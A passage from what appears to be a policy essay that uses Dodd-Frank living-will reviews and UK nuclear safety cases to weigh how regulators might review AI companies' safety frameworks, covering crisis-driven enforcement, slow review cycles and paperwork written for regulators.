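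The financial crisis makes it harder to tell how much the law itself contributed. The crisis gave Congress a reason to require living wills, gave regulators a reason to take them seriously, and left banks poorly placed to object. If Congress had passed the same law in a calm year, the agencies might have enforced it less firmly. An AI law that copied the powers in Dodd-Frank might therefore produce weaker reviews without a similar crisis.

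Slow reviews are a bigger problem for AI. The largest banks filed their 2014 plans before they had received feedback on their 2013 plans, so the agencies told them to use that feedback in their 2015 plans. At the pace the British institute has measured, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can reliably complete would grow by a factor of about three and a half during a nine-month review. Nuclear operators normally reassess their safety cases in full every ten years, which would make little sense for AI.

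Official review can also change what companies write, sometimes for the worse. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation announced simpler guidance to help make safety cases practical documents again, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". An AI company expecting a regulator to grade its framework might likewise write it for the regulator instead of its own engineers.

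Even a careful review may not establish whether a plan would work. When GAO examined the living wills in 2016, none of the largest banks had yet used one in bankruptcy. The agencies could show that the plans had become more detailed and that banks had changed their structures and contracts, but they could not show that a bank could fail safely.
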